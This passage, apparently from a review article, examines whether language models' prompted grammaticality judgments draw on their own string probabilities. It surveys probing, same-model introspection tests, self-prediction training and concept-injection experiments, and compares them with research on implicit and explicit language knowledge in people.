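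Across all the questions, the probe's K was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best output-based score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) always beat the answer probability, another case in which a prompted judgment outperforms a readout in tuned models. Because Gekhman and colleagues could try only a few output-based scores, a better prompt might close some of the gap.

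For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model had not written it once in 1,000 attempts. A preference for probable answers cannot explain this, since these answers were extremely improbable. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, because the samples often did not include the correct answer. When the correct answer was added to the samples, accuracy was 32.0%.

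Neither of these studies tested popular misconceptions. Orgad and colleagues found that probes were fairly good at identifying questions on which a model gave many different answers (AUCs of 0.84 to 0.90), but much worse at identifying those on which it kept repeating the same wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67). A model's hidden states may represent a thoroughly learned falsehood much as they represent a fact.

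### Encoded information and used information

A probe may find information in a model's hidden states that plays no part in what the model does. The probe's success would then show that the information is available to a researcher, but it would be misleading to call it the model's knowledge.

The objection is especially strong when researchers compare a probe with string probability. In a model that processes text from left to right, the hidden state at the final period can affect only what comes after it, so it can't change the probability of the sentence, which the model has already computed word by word. The probe can draw on the whole sentence, while the model predicted each word from only the words before it. The probe's higher score therefore doesn't mean that the model failed to use the same information when it predicted the words. A prompted judgment also comes after the whole sentence,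 so it could in principle use what the probe finds.

There is some reason to think that models use such information. Training shapes hidden states through their effect on predictions, so a model is more likely to represent a property that helps it predict. Li and Kim mention a proposal that truth is such a property, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. Careless sentences may also cluster, in which case registering an error at the period would help the model predict what follows, but Li and Kim note that nobody has checked this for grammaticality.

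Changing the hidden states would give better evidence. If researchers shift them along the probe's direction and the model's next words or judgments change accordingly, the direction affects behavior. Gekhman and colleagues cite studies in which such steering led models to answer correctly where they had failed before. But this shows only that a model can respond to the information when someone amplifies it. Neither of the 2026 studies on grammaticality intervened on the hidden states in this way, and Li and Kim leave to future work the causal links between a model's representations of sentence structure and the boundary they found.

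## Whether a model consults its own probabilities when it judges

A model can judge accurately, and agree with its own probabilities, without consulting them. For example, suppose two companies train language models on much the same text. Both models learn that "are" follows "The keys to the cabinet", and both pick the sentence with "are" when asked which is better. The first model's judgments then match both its own probabilities and the second model's, which it cannot access.

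*Introspection* here means a model's use of its own internal state to report on itself. To show that a model introspects, researchers must find that its judgments predict its own probabilities better than they predict a nearly identical model's. Song and colleagues designed their experiment around this comparison.

### The same-model test

Song and colleagues computed the two difference scores described earlier for each sentence pair and each of their 21 open models: a readout score from the sentences' probabilities and a judgment score from the prompted replies. They then correlated each model's judgment scores with the readout scores of all 21 models. Of the 441 combinations, 21 paired a model with itself.

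Easy pairs are little help, because every model gives the same answer to them by both methods. The main analysis therefore used only the 294 of the 1,048 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed with the rest.

A higher correlation within a model than between models would not be enough, since no model is as similar to it as it is to itself. Song and colleagues controlled for this in two ways. They measured the similarity of two models by the correlation between their readout scores, which involves no prompting. They also sorted the combinations by how the models were related. The closest relatives were copies of OLMo-2, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, that had learned from the same data with different random seeds. A regression then estimated

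correlation(judgments of A, readout of B) = a + b × similarity(A, B) + c

where c depends on how the two models are related and is zero when A and B are the same model. If models introspect, c should be negative for every other relation, because judgments should predict another model's probabilities less well than similarity alone would suggest. Song and colleagues found a = 0.032, b = 0.103 and these values of c:

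| Model B | c | Reliably different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of A with a different seed | +0.004 | No |
| Base or tuned version of A | +0.020 | No |
| Another model from A's family | +0.052 | Yes |
| Unrelated model | +0.050 | Yes |

According to this equation, a model's judgments correlate at 0.135 with its own readout, which has a similarity of 1, and equally well with the readout of another model from the same family, which has a similarity of only 0.5. If the judgments were noisy reports of the model's own probabilities, and nothing else linked them to the other model's probabilities, the second correlation should be about half the first.

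The positive values do not mean that models have worse access to themselves than to others. The regression assumes a straight-line relation between similarity and correlation, and a curved one could produce the same values. It also treats the 441 combinations as independent although every model appears in many of them, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

The correlations between judgments and readouts were all low, never exceeding 0.25 on the 294 pairs, even within a single model. This fits the kappa of about 0.25 reported earlier for the two methods' choices. Including the easy pairs raised the correlations, to an average of about 0.36 among the OLMo models, but a model still had no advantage in predicting itself.

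### Choosing words that make no sense

Judging grammar may require an unusually sophisticated kind of introspection, so Song and colleagues also tried a simpler task. They gave the models the beginning of a text and two possible next words of similar frequency. The readout compared the words' probabilities, while the prompts asked, for example, which word the model was more likely to produce. There were four sets of 1,000 items:

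| Source | End of the given text | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | … his love to her and proposing | "marriage" or "fielder" |
| News | … use olive oil as their | "base" or "untrained" |
| Nonsense | … allay tolerant spite despite | "stark" or "crusader" |
| Random words | … polished fatalism baryta | "inadmissible" or "savours" |

Each nonsense item is a news sentence with every word replaced by another of the same part of speech. In the last two sets, neither choice is correct, so models cannot agree merely because both have found the right answer. A model's ability to consult its own probabilities, if it had one, would therefore be easier to detect.

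In all four sets, a model's judgments again correlated more strongly with the probabilities of models more similar to it. The correlation with its own probabilities was no higher than this similarity would predict. Larger models' judgments predicted probabilities better, including those of other models. This suggests that larger models are better at judging which words are likely in general, rather than at reporting their own preferences.

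The OLMo models allow the closest comparison, because they include the copies with different seeds:

| Items | Correlation with other OLMo models' readouts | Change when the readout is the model's own |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, 294 pairs | 0.145 | −0.011 |
| Grammar, all pairs | 0.362 | +0.001 |
| Wikipedia | 0.354 | +0.007 |
| News | 0.395 | +0.003 |
| Nonsense | 0.155 | +0.006 |
| Random words | 0.180 | +0.008 |

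None of the changes is statistically reliable. But even with random words, the judgments carried some information about other models' probabilities. Models may share cues such as the frequency of a word's exact form, which Song and colleagues had not fully matched.

### What the null result can support

Finding no advantage is informative only if the test could have detected one. The copies with different seeds are the fairest comparison, but they are so alike that introspection would be hard to detect. Suppose a model's judgments depend on its own probabilities and correlate with them at 0.20, and its copy's probabilities correlate with its own at 0.97. The judgments would then correlate with the copy's probabilities at 0.20 × 0.97, or 0.194. This is only 0.006 lower, a gap about the size of the unreliable differences in the table. Song and colleagues could not distinguish the copies' similarity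 from a perfect match, so the true advantage might be even smaller.

The less similar models are therefore important evidence, because a model that relied mainly on its own probabilities should predict theirs clearly less well than its own. The regression showed no sign of this beyond the effect of similarity. The result is less secure for large models, which answer the prompts best. In a separate analysis of models with at least 70 billion parameters, c was slightly but not reliably negative on the 294 pairs, both for unrelated models and for models from the same family. That analysis included few models and no copies with different seeds.

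The prompts also limit the conclusion. Only three of the eight grammar prompts were about what the model itself would produce. The others were about English, and answering them well means ignoring much of what affects a string's probability, such as how rare its message is. Song and colleagues averaged over all eight, which would dilute an advantage that appeared only on the prompts about the model.

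They nevertheless conclude that the knowledge behind prompted judgments is distinct from the knowledge that models use to assign probabilities. Their results better support the narrower claim that these models do not mainly judge sentences by consulting their string probabilities. A model could represent grammaticality internally and use that representation both to predict words and to answer questions. Its judgments and probabilities would then draw on the same knowledge, but the judgments would not be reports of the probabilities. If similar models had similar representations, none would have an advantage in predicting itself.

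### Models trained to predict themselves

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, had found an advantage when they asked models about their own behavior in hypothetical situations. For instance, a model might complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". In a separate conversation, the researchers would ask it for the second character of the reply it would give to that prompt. The correct answer is "u", and the model had to give it without writing out any reasoning.

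Without special training, models were poor at predicting their own behavior, doing about as well as if they had always given the most common answer to each type of question. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior and tested it on new kinds of task, where GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

They also trained other models on the same facts. If the training examples contained everything needed for the predictions, another capable model should have done equally well. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, so more examples did not close the gap.

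One of their tests measured how well a model predicts its own probabilities. If a model asked for an animal writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, then the second letter of its reply is "a" 70% of the time. A model that predicted itself perfectly would give "a" a probability of 0.7. On a task of this kind, training Llama to predict its own behavior reduced the average error in such probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 points, while the error of a model trained on another's behavior fell only to 21.3. The training examples contained only the most likely answer, so they did not show how likely the alternatives were.

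Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate their own reply and then extract the requested property from it. This would explain why they failed when the reply was long. Trained models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a reply. They were also no better than another model at predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked, "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time.

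### Does similarity explain the difference?

Song and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Binder and colleagues because the earlier study trained models to predict themselves and did not control for similarity between models.

The first reason fits the earlier study's results, because its models did poorly before training. Neither study therefore gives strong evidence that ordinary models have this ability. Training might teach a model to use information about itself that it already had, or it might create a new mechanism for the task.

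The second reason is plausible but untested. Binder and colleagues compared models from different families or generations, such as Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. GPT-4o may have failed to predict Llama because it had learned different associations, and a close copy of Llama might have succeeded. Training both Llama and such a copy on facts about Llama would show how much of Llama's advantage in predicting itself remains. The copy would still have to behave differently from Llama often enough for any advantage to show.

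Another experiment by Binder and colleagues is harder to explain by similarity, because it involved two closely related versions of the same model. They further trained a GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behavior, using 1,000 replies by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed its behavior, but the new examples included no questions about that behavior. On prompts where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time.

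The predictions must have depended on something that changed along with the behavior. The model may have simulated its new replies, or the extra training may have changed two separate sets of associations in a similar way. Either way, the experiment shows that self-predictions can follow a change in a model without further training in self-prediction. A comparable test for grammar would train a model on text that changes its preference between two constructions but never discusses them, then check whether its judgments also change.

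### Privileged self-access

The disagreement is partly about what should count as introspection. Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a lightweight definition that counts a report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. In their example, a model writes a sentence and infers from it whether its sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each token, is high or low.

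Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this would include a person who learns of a fever by reading a thermometer, which anyone else could read too. They require *privileged self-access*: the process must give more reliable information about the system's internal states than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

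They tested the temperature example on two GPT-4 models and two Gemini models. Each model wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then judged its own temperature. The sentence had to be factual, crazy or of no specified type. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, regardless of the actual setting. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models.

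This is good evidence that the models were judging the style of the text. It is only weak evidence about whether they have access to their probabilities, because software normally applies the temperature after the network has computed its token scores. The network has no direct record of the setting, which can be inferred only from the resulting words.

Their definition also sets an unusual standard for grammaticality judgments. Anyone with a model's weights can compute a sentence's probability by running the model on that sentence alone. This is more reliable than prompting the model for a judgment, and it takes less computation because the prompt would be longer than the sentence. Under a strict reading of the definition, a judgment based entirely on that probability would therefore not count as introspection. The test with nearly identical models suits the question here better, since it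 examines where the judgment comes from, regardless of whether a better source is available.

Researchers still use the stricter idea. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) bases its definition of privileged access on it. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trains models to report low-level internal signals, but leaves open whether models without such training have privileged access. The paper suggests training a separate model to predict the original model's responses, much as Binder and colleagues did.

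### Injecting a concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested introspection at Anthropic by changing a model's hidden states. He recorded a Claude model's hidden state as it prepared to answer "Tell me about" a word, such as "dust", and subtracted the average hidden state for other words to get a set of numbers that represents the concept. He then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into it, asked whether it detected one, and added those numbers to its hidden states as it processed the question and replied.

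Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and strength. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the injection before using the word, so it could not have inferred the concept from its own reply. In 100 trials without an injection, the model never claimed to detect one. Injections did not make it more likely to say "yes" to unrelated questions. The base models he tested had many false alarms, and their scores were no better than zero after he subtracted these.

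A second experiment comes closer than concept detection to testing whether a model knows the probability of a sentence. Lindsey inserted an unsuitable word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also injected the word's concept into the model's earlier hidden states, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended. The visible text was the same in both conditions, so the difference must have come from the hidden states. This suggests that some models can compare a word with what they were about to say, though Lindsey did not measure whether their answers varied with the word's probability.

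He thinks Binder and colleagues' results show self-modeling rather than introspection. In his view, a model predicts itself well because it can use its own learned abstractions, which does not require representing its own processing as such. That distinction matters less for grammaticality judgments than for claims about self-awareness, because a model that simulated its own word choices and reported the result would still be using its own probabilities.

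### Replications and critiques

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that a model could pass the injection test by noticing that something is unusual, without specifically detecting a change to its hidden states. They added a third condition with no injection, in which they prompted the model to believe it was obsessed with a concept and to relate everything to that concept.

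Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced the basic result and detected some injections with very few false alarms. But they also reported an injection when the researchers had changed only the prompt. When a manipulated prompt was one of the answer choices, they could not reliably tell it apart from an injection. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude model because outsiders cannot alter its hidden states. Their experiment therefore shows a weakness in the test but does not show what Claude was doing.

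Lederman and Mahowald (2026) make a related criticism in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, which Singh and colleagues summarize as finding that models can detect an anomaly but often cannot identify the injected concept, and guess common words instead. Lindsey's 20% includes only correctly named concepts, so general anomaly detection does not fully explain his result. Fine-tuning can make detection much more reliable. Singh and colleagues cite work by Rivera and Africa in which a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model detected 95.5% of injections without a false alarm.

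Singh and colleagues also re-examined a study in which models learned from examples to label texts describing actions, some of them unethical. Researchers had derived the labels from the models' own hidden states. A simple classifier given only the initial representations of the words, before the network had processed them in context, predicted many of the labels as well as the models did. The labels were evidently predictable from the text, so the models could succeed without access to their hidden states. Two similar models can likewise agree about a sentence because of what is in its text.

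The best-controlled positive result that Singh and colleagues describe concerns preferences. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people, using random weights for properties of things like apartments and refrigerators. The training examples never stated the weights. When the models were asked about the weights in a separate conversation, their reports correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. The models could not have guessed random weights from common sense, and untrained models failed to do so. The trained models may still have stored a description of their preferences during training instead of examining how they made a particular choice.

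The experiments by Song, Hu and Mahowald are the most direct tests here of whether a model can access its string and word probabilities. Binder and colleagues test this access for short replies after training. The injection and preference experiments concern other internal states. A model might detect an injected concept and still be unable to report which of two sentences it assigns a higher probability.

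### Comprehension and production

If models do not consult their string probabilities when they judge sentences, one could conclude that they are only reciting facts. In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak compares knowledge of such facts to knowing a bread recipe or a chess opening. On this view, string probabilities would be the proper measure of a model's knowledge of language, and the accuracy of its judgments would be irrelevant.

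Pasternak notes that the case against introspection rests on null results, and prefers the reading mentioned earlier, that prompts measure something like comprehension and probabilities measure something like production. This reading would hold even if models do not introspect, and it treats both abilities as real parts of a model's knowledge of language.

Pasternak acknowledges that the division is imperfect. A model must interpret "keys" as a plural subject to give "are" a high probability after "The keys to the cabinet", so string probabilities depend on comprehension too. *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) proposes measuring the difference between production and perception from token probabilities alone, citing Hu and Levy's evidence that prompted judgments are unreliable. If both can be measured from token probabilities, comparing prompts with probabilities is not the same as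 comparing comprehension with production.

Pasternak suggests testing models with prompts that do not ask about language, such as requests to write code. To test a model's knowledge of stress, a researcher could tell it that "Ana only gave BOB a book" and ask whether Carol might also have received one from Ana. A model that had only memorized statements about stress might judge such sentences correctly but fail to draw the right conclusion from them. If a model did well at both tasks and made its mistakes on the same sentences, its judgments would more likely reflect the knowledge it uses to understand language, even if they did not match its string probabilities.

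## Implicit and explicit knowledge of language in people

Most English speakers say "the keys to the cabinet are" without thinking about grammar, and many could not explain why "is" would be wrong. Psychologists call knowledge *implicit* if a person uses it without being aware of it, as in fluent speech, and *explicit* if the person is aware of it and can usually put it into words, like a rule learned at school. The two kinds are hard to separate even in people, so it may be a mistake to treat a language model's string probabilities as its implicit knowledge and its prompted judgments as its explicit knowledge.

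### Learning an invented grammar

In experiments that began in 1967, the psychologist Arthur Reber had people study strings of letters that followed rules he did not reveal. One of his grammars uses the letters M, R, T, V and X and produces strings such as VXM, VXVT and MTTVRX. The participants then sorted new strings as grammatical or ungrammatical. Most did better than chance but could not state the rules. Reber concluded that they had unconsciously learned the structure of the grammar.

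Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, suspected that people had learned something simpler: which pairs of letters occur. They had 59 students study 20 grammatical strings for ten minutes, while another 30 studied only a list of 51 letter pairs. Each pair was about as common in the list as in the strings. For example, XV made up 6 of the 82 pairs in the strings and 4 of the 51 in the list. Nobody could learn from such a list how whole strings are built, but the two groups' judgments of new strings did not differ.

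In a second experiment, some of the ungrammatical strings contained only permitted pairs, placed where the grammar does not allow them. People were very poor at judging these strings, though still better than chance, so knowledge of pairs explains most of their success but perhaps not all of it. *A reinterpretation of some earlier evidence for abstractiveness of implicitly acquired knowledge* similarly reports that a pattern of correlations Reber and Lewis had taken as evidence of abstract knowledge also appeared in people who had studied only pairs.

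The dispute is also about whether people are aware of what they have learned. Perruchet and Pacteau asked a separate group which letter pairs they recognized, and used the answers to simulate judgments of whole strings. The simulation accounted for people's actual performance. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, likewise found that people's assessments of isolated parts of strings could account for how they classified whole strings.

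These results make it doubtful that people had unconsciously learned a whole grammar, but they do not show how conscious the knowledge of letter pairs was. Someone could recognize XV because it feels familiar, without realizing that this feeling guided an earlier judgment. Rebuschat (2013), in *Measuring implicit and explicit knowledge in second language research*, reviews three kinds of measure: asking people afterwards what they noticed, comparing direct with indirect tests, and subjective measures, such as asking people whether they were guessing. A person may seem unaware by one measure and aware by another. Free reports can also miss conscious knowledge because of their auxiliary demands, since describing a rule from memory is harder than recognizing a pair of letters.

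### Five tests for second-language learners

People who learn a second language in class are a useful comparison, because teachers tell them many of the rules. In 1992, Green and Hecht asked 300 German learners of English to correct faulty sentences and state the rule each one broke. The learners corrected 78% of the sentences but gave the right rule for only 46%. Green and Hecht suggested that the learners had implicit knowledge beyond the rules they could state. Ellis (2005), in *Measuring Implicit and Explicit Knowledge of a Second Language*, points out that the learners may instead have consciously known some rules they could not explain.

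Ellis tried to separate the two kinds of knowledge by giving the same five tests to 91 learners of English and 20 native speakers. Most of the learners spoke Chinese as their first language. On average, the learners had studied English for ten years but had lived in an English-speaking country for only about two. The tests covered 17 points of grammar on which learners often make mistakes, such as "Liao is still living in his rich uncle house".

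| Test | Task | Learners' score | Native speakers' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Hear a statement, say whether you agree with it, then repeat it in correct English | 51% | 94% |
| Storytelling | Retell a story aloud within three minutes | 72% | 99% |
| Timed judgment | Judge each of 68 written sentences within 1.8 to 6.24 seconds | 54% | 80% |
| Untimed judgment | Judge the same content without a time limit | 82% | 96% |
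| Knowledge of rules | Choose the rule that explains an error, and find items such as prepositions in a text | 53% | 57% |

The native speakers did far better than the learners on the first three tests but only slightly better at identifying rules and parts of speech. This is consistent with the idea that growing up with a language mainly builds implicit knowledge.

Ellis then ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each group corresponds to a factor, and a test's *loading* shows how strongly its scores go with that factor. Ellis interpreted the first factor as implicit knowledge and the second as explicit knowledge:

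| Test | Loading on first factor | Loading on second factor |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| Storytelling | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Timed judgment | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Untimed judgment | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Knowledge of rules | 0.10 | 0.93 |

The two judgment tests used the same question but loaded mainly on different factors. Ellis attributes this to the time limit, which leaves learners little opportunity to think of a rule, so they go by what sounds right. Without the limit, they can also check the sentence against rules they know. During the untimed test, he asked them whether they had used a rule or gone by feel. Those who reported using rules more often were somewhat better at rejecting bad sentences in that test (a correlation of 0.32), but hardly any better in the timed one.

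Grammaticality mattered as well as time. Without a time limit, learners' accuracy on grammatical sentences correlated at 0.58 with the imitation test and at 0.27 with knowledge of rules. For ungrammatical sentences, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.63. Learners seem to rely more on whether a sentence sounds right when they accept a good one, and more on knowing what is wrong when they reject a bad one. When Ellis counted only the ungrammatical sentences, the untimed test's loading on the first factor fell from 0.52 to 0.27. A single accuracy figure for a judgment test can therefore reflect two kinds of knowledge.

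### Do timed judgments measure implicit knowledge?

Ellis set the number of factors at two, and the second explained less of the variation in scores than a single average test would. Critics later argued that he should have used a confirmatory factor analysis, which checks how well a grouping specified in advance fits the data, instead of an exploratory one, which finds groups of tests. In their view, the study had not shown that the five tests measure just two things, implicit and explicit knowledge. Other researchers have since found the same two groups using four of the tests, which makes the grouping more credible but does not establish what the two groups represent.

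The first three tests required people to respond quickly, so the first factor might reflect speed rather than lack of awareness. Robert DeKeyser, a second-language researcher, has suggested that with enough practice, explicit knowledge can become so automatic that it works just like implicit knowledge. A learner could then apply a rule within the time limit, and the timed test would measure both kinds. Jan Hulstijn, another researcher in the field, disagrees. He thinks practice speeds up the use of rules only to some extent and that a fundamental difference between the two kinds of knowledge remains.

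The design also makes the two judgment tests hard to compare. Learners took the untimed test straight after the timed one, with the same content, so some of the rise from 54% to 82% may come from seeing the material twice. The timed test also counted unanswered sentences as errors, which penalizes slow readers regardless of what they know. Finally, people were generally more certain when they used a rule than when they went by feel, the opposite of what Ellis had predicted.

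Ellis calls the work exploratory and claims only that the tests give "relatively" separate measures of the two kinds of knowledge. A purer test of implicit knowledge might avoid judgments, for example by measuring whether readers slow down at an error while reading for meaning.

### What linguists assume about judgments

Linguists have long built theories of grammar on native speakers' judgments. Schütze (2019, first published in 1996) gives several reasons for not relying only on recordings of speech. Many revealing sentences are too rare to turn up in recordings. Recordings also contain no direct evidence that a sentence is impossible, and it is hard to tell a slip of the tongue from something the speaker would stand by. A more controversial reason is that judgments may show the structure of language apart from its use in communication.

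Schütze writes that a judgment is "just another sort of performance", affected by at least as many outside influences as speech is. He rejects some linguists' hope that judgments would reveal competence more directly than speech does because a person judging a sentence does not have to produce it. The influences he covers include the instructions, the order of the sentences, repetition, literacy, training in linguistics and how quickly people have to answer. Memory also affects judgments, as in the earlier sentence about the rat. Schütze also quotes Levelt and colleagues, who argued in 1977 that the ability to judge sentences develops late in childhood and depends heavily on teaching.

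Birdsong (1989), in *Metalinguistic Performance and Interlinguistic Competence*, had already challenged the assumption that judgments straightforwardly reflect what people know about their language, but he wanted researchers to keep using them, with better experiments and supporting evidence from other kinds of data. Schütze agrees that judgments are indispensable but objects to how linguists collect them, often without experimental controls and with the theorist as the only judge. Keller, reviewing Schütze's book, describes each judgment as the result of a small experiment on a speaker, which makes it behavioral data like a reaction time.

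Instructions and order also change models' answers, even though models do not get tired. Schütze discusses skeptics' worry that linguists are describing people's intuitions about sentences, which may differ from the knowledge people use to speak and understand. Futrell and Mahowald raise the same possibility for models, suggesting that answering questions about grammar and writing ordinary text may involve different systems.

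### How far the comparison with models goes

Hu and colleagues compare models with people, noting that people can produce well-formed sentences without being able to state the rules. They cite Birdsong and Chomsky for this distinction. A model's probabilities and stated judgments can also differ. In text-davinci-003, the probabilities favored the right sentences while the judgments stayed near chance.

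But Dentella and colleagues asked models for yes/no judgments, not for statements of rules, and in people such judgments don't clearly belong to either implicit or explicit knowledge. In Ellis's study, scores on timed judgments grouped with scores on storytelling, and he tested knowledge of rules separately. Song and colleagues say acceptability judgments can reveal people's implicit knowledge of linguistic rules. If prompted judgments are the models' version of these human judgments, treating them simply as explicit knowledge is inconsistent.

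String probabilities are not a good match for implicit knowledge either. A researcher can compute one for any sentence, including sentences the model would never write, and the result depends partly on how common the message is, so these probabilities are not a record of unreflective speech. Models also learn largely from written text, much of it edited. When a writer looks up the rule for "who" and "whom" and corrects a sentence, a model may learn to predict the corrected version. Its probabilities can therefore reflect rules that people applied consciously.

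In people, the two kinds of knowledge may also have partly different origins. Ellis's learners did better on the timed judgments if they had started English younger, and were better at rejecting bad sentences without a time limit if they had taken more years of lessons. Both correlations were weak (−0.23 with starting age and 0.27 with years of lessons), and the other tests in each group showed no reliable relation of this kind. A language model can learn both how people use a construction and what linguists write about it by predicting the next token in the same body of text. Its explicit knowledge may come from grammar books, as may have happened with Lapa's judgments of Ukrainian forms of address, instead of from reflection on its own use of language.

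The most basic difference between people and models here is awareness, which is part of how implicit and explicit knowledge are defined in people. A model's readout and its judgments can disagree because of sentence length, word frequency or a badly placed cut-off between "yes" and "no", none of which involves a difference in awareness. Calling the readout implicit therefore adds a claim about awareness that comparing scores does not test. Ellis's time limit also has no exact equivalent in models. The nearest might be to compare immediate answers with answers given after written reasoning, but both would be prompted judgments.

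The methods of this research apply to language models better than its terms do. Perruchet and Pacteau showed that people can sort strings well by knowing which letters go together, without knowing the grammar. A model's probabilities may likewise reflect familiar word sequences rather than grammar, since even a 5-gram model did better than chance on BLiMP. Perruchet and Pacteau's second experiment suggests including test sentences whose short word sequences are all normal and whose errors appear only in the sentence as a whole.

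Second-language researchers disagree about whether explicit knowledge can turn into implicit knowledge, a question that may be easier to study in models than in people. Ellis explains that a proper test would have to teach people a rule, check that they know it explicitly, and then track whether practice makes that knowledge implicit. With a model, a researcher could add training text that describes an invented rule but contains no sentences that follow it, then measure string probabilities on minimal pairs that test the rule. If the model began assigning higher probabilities to the correct sentences, the description it had learned would be affecting its predictions of ordinary text. If it could only answer questions about the rule, the description would not have affected those predictions, at least for that rule and that amount of training.
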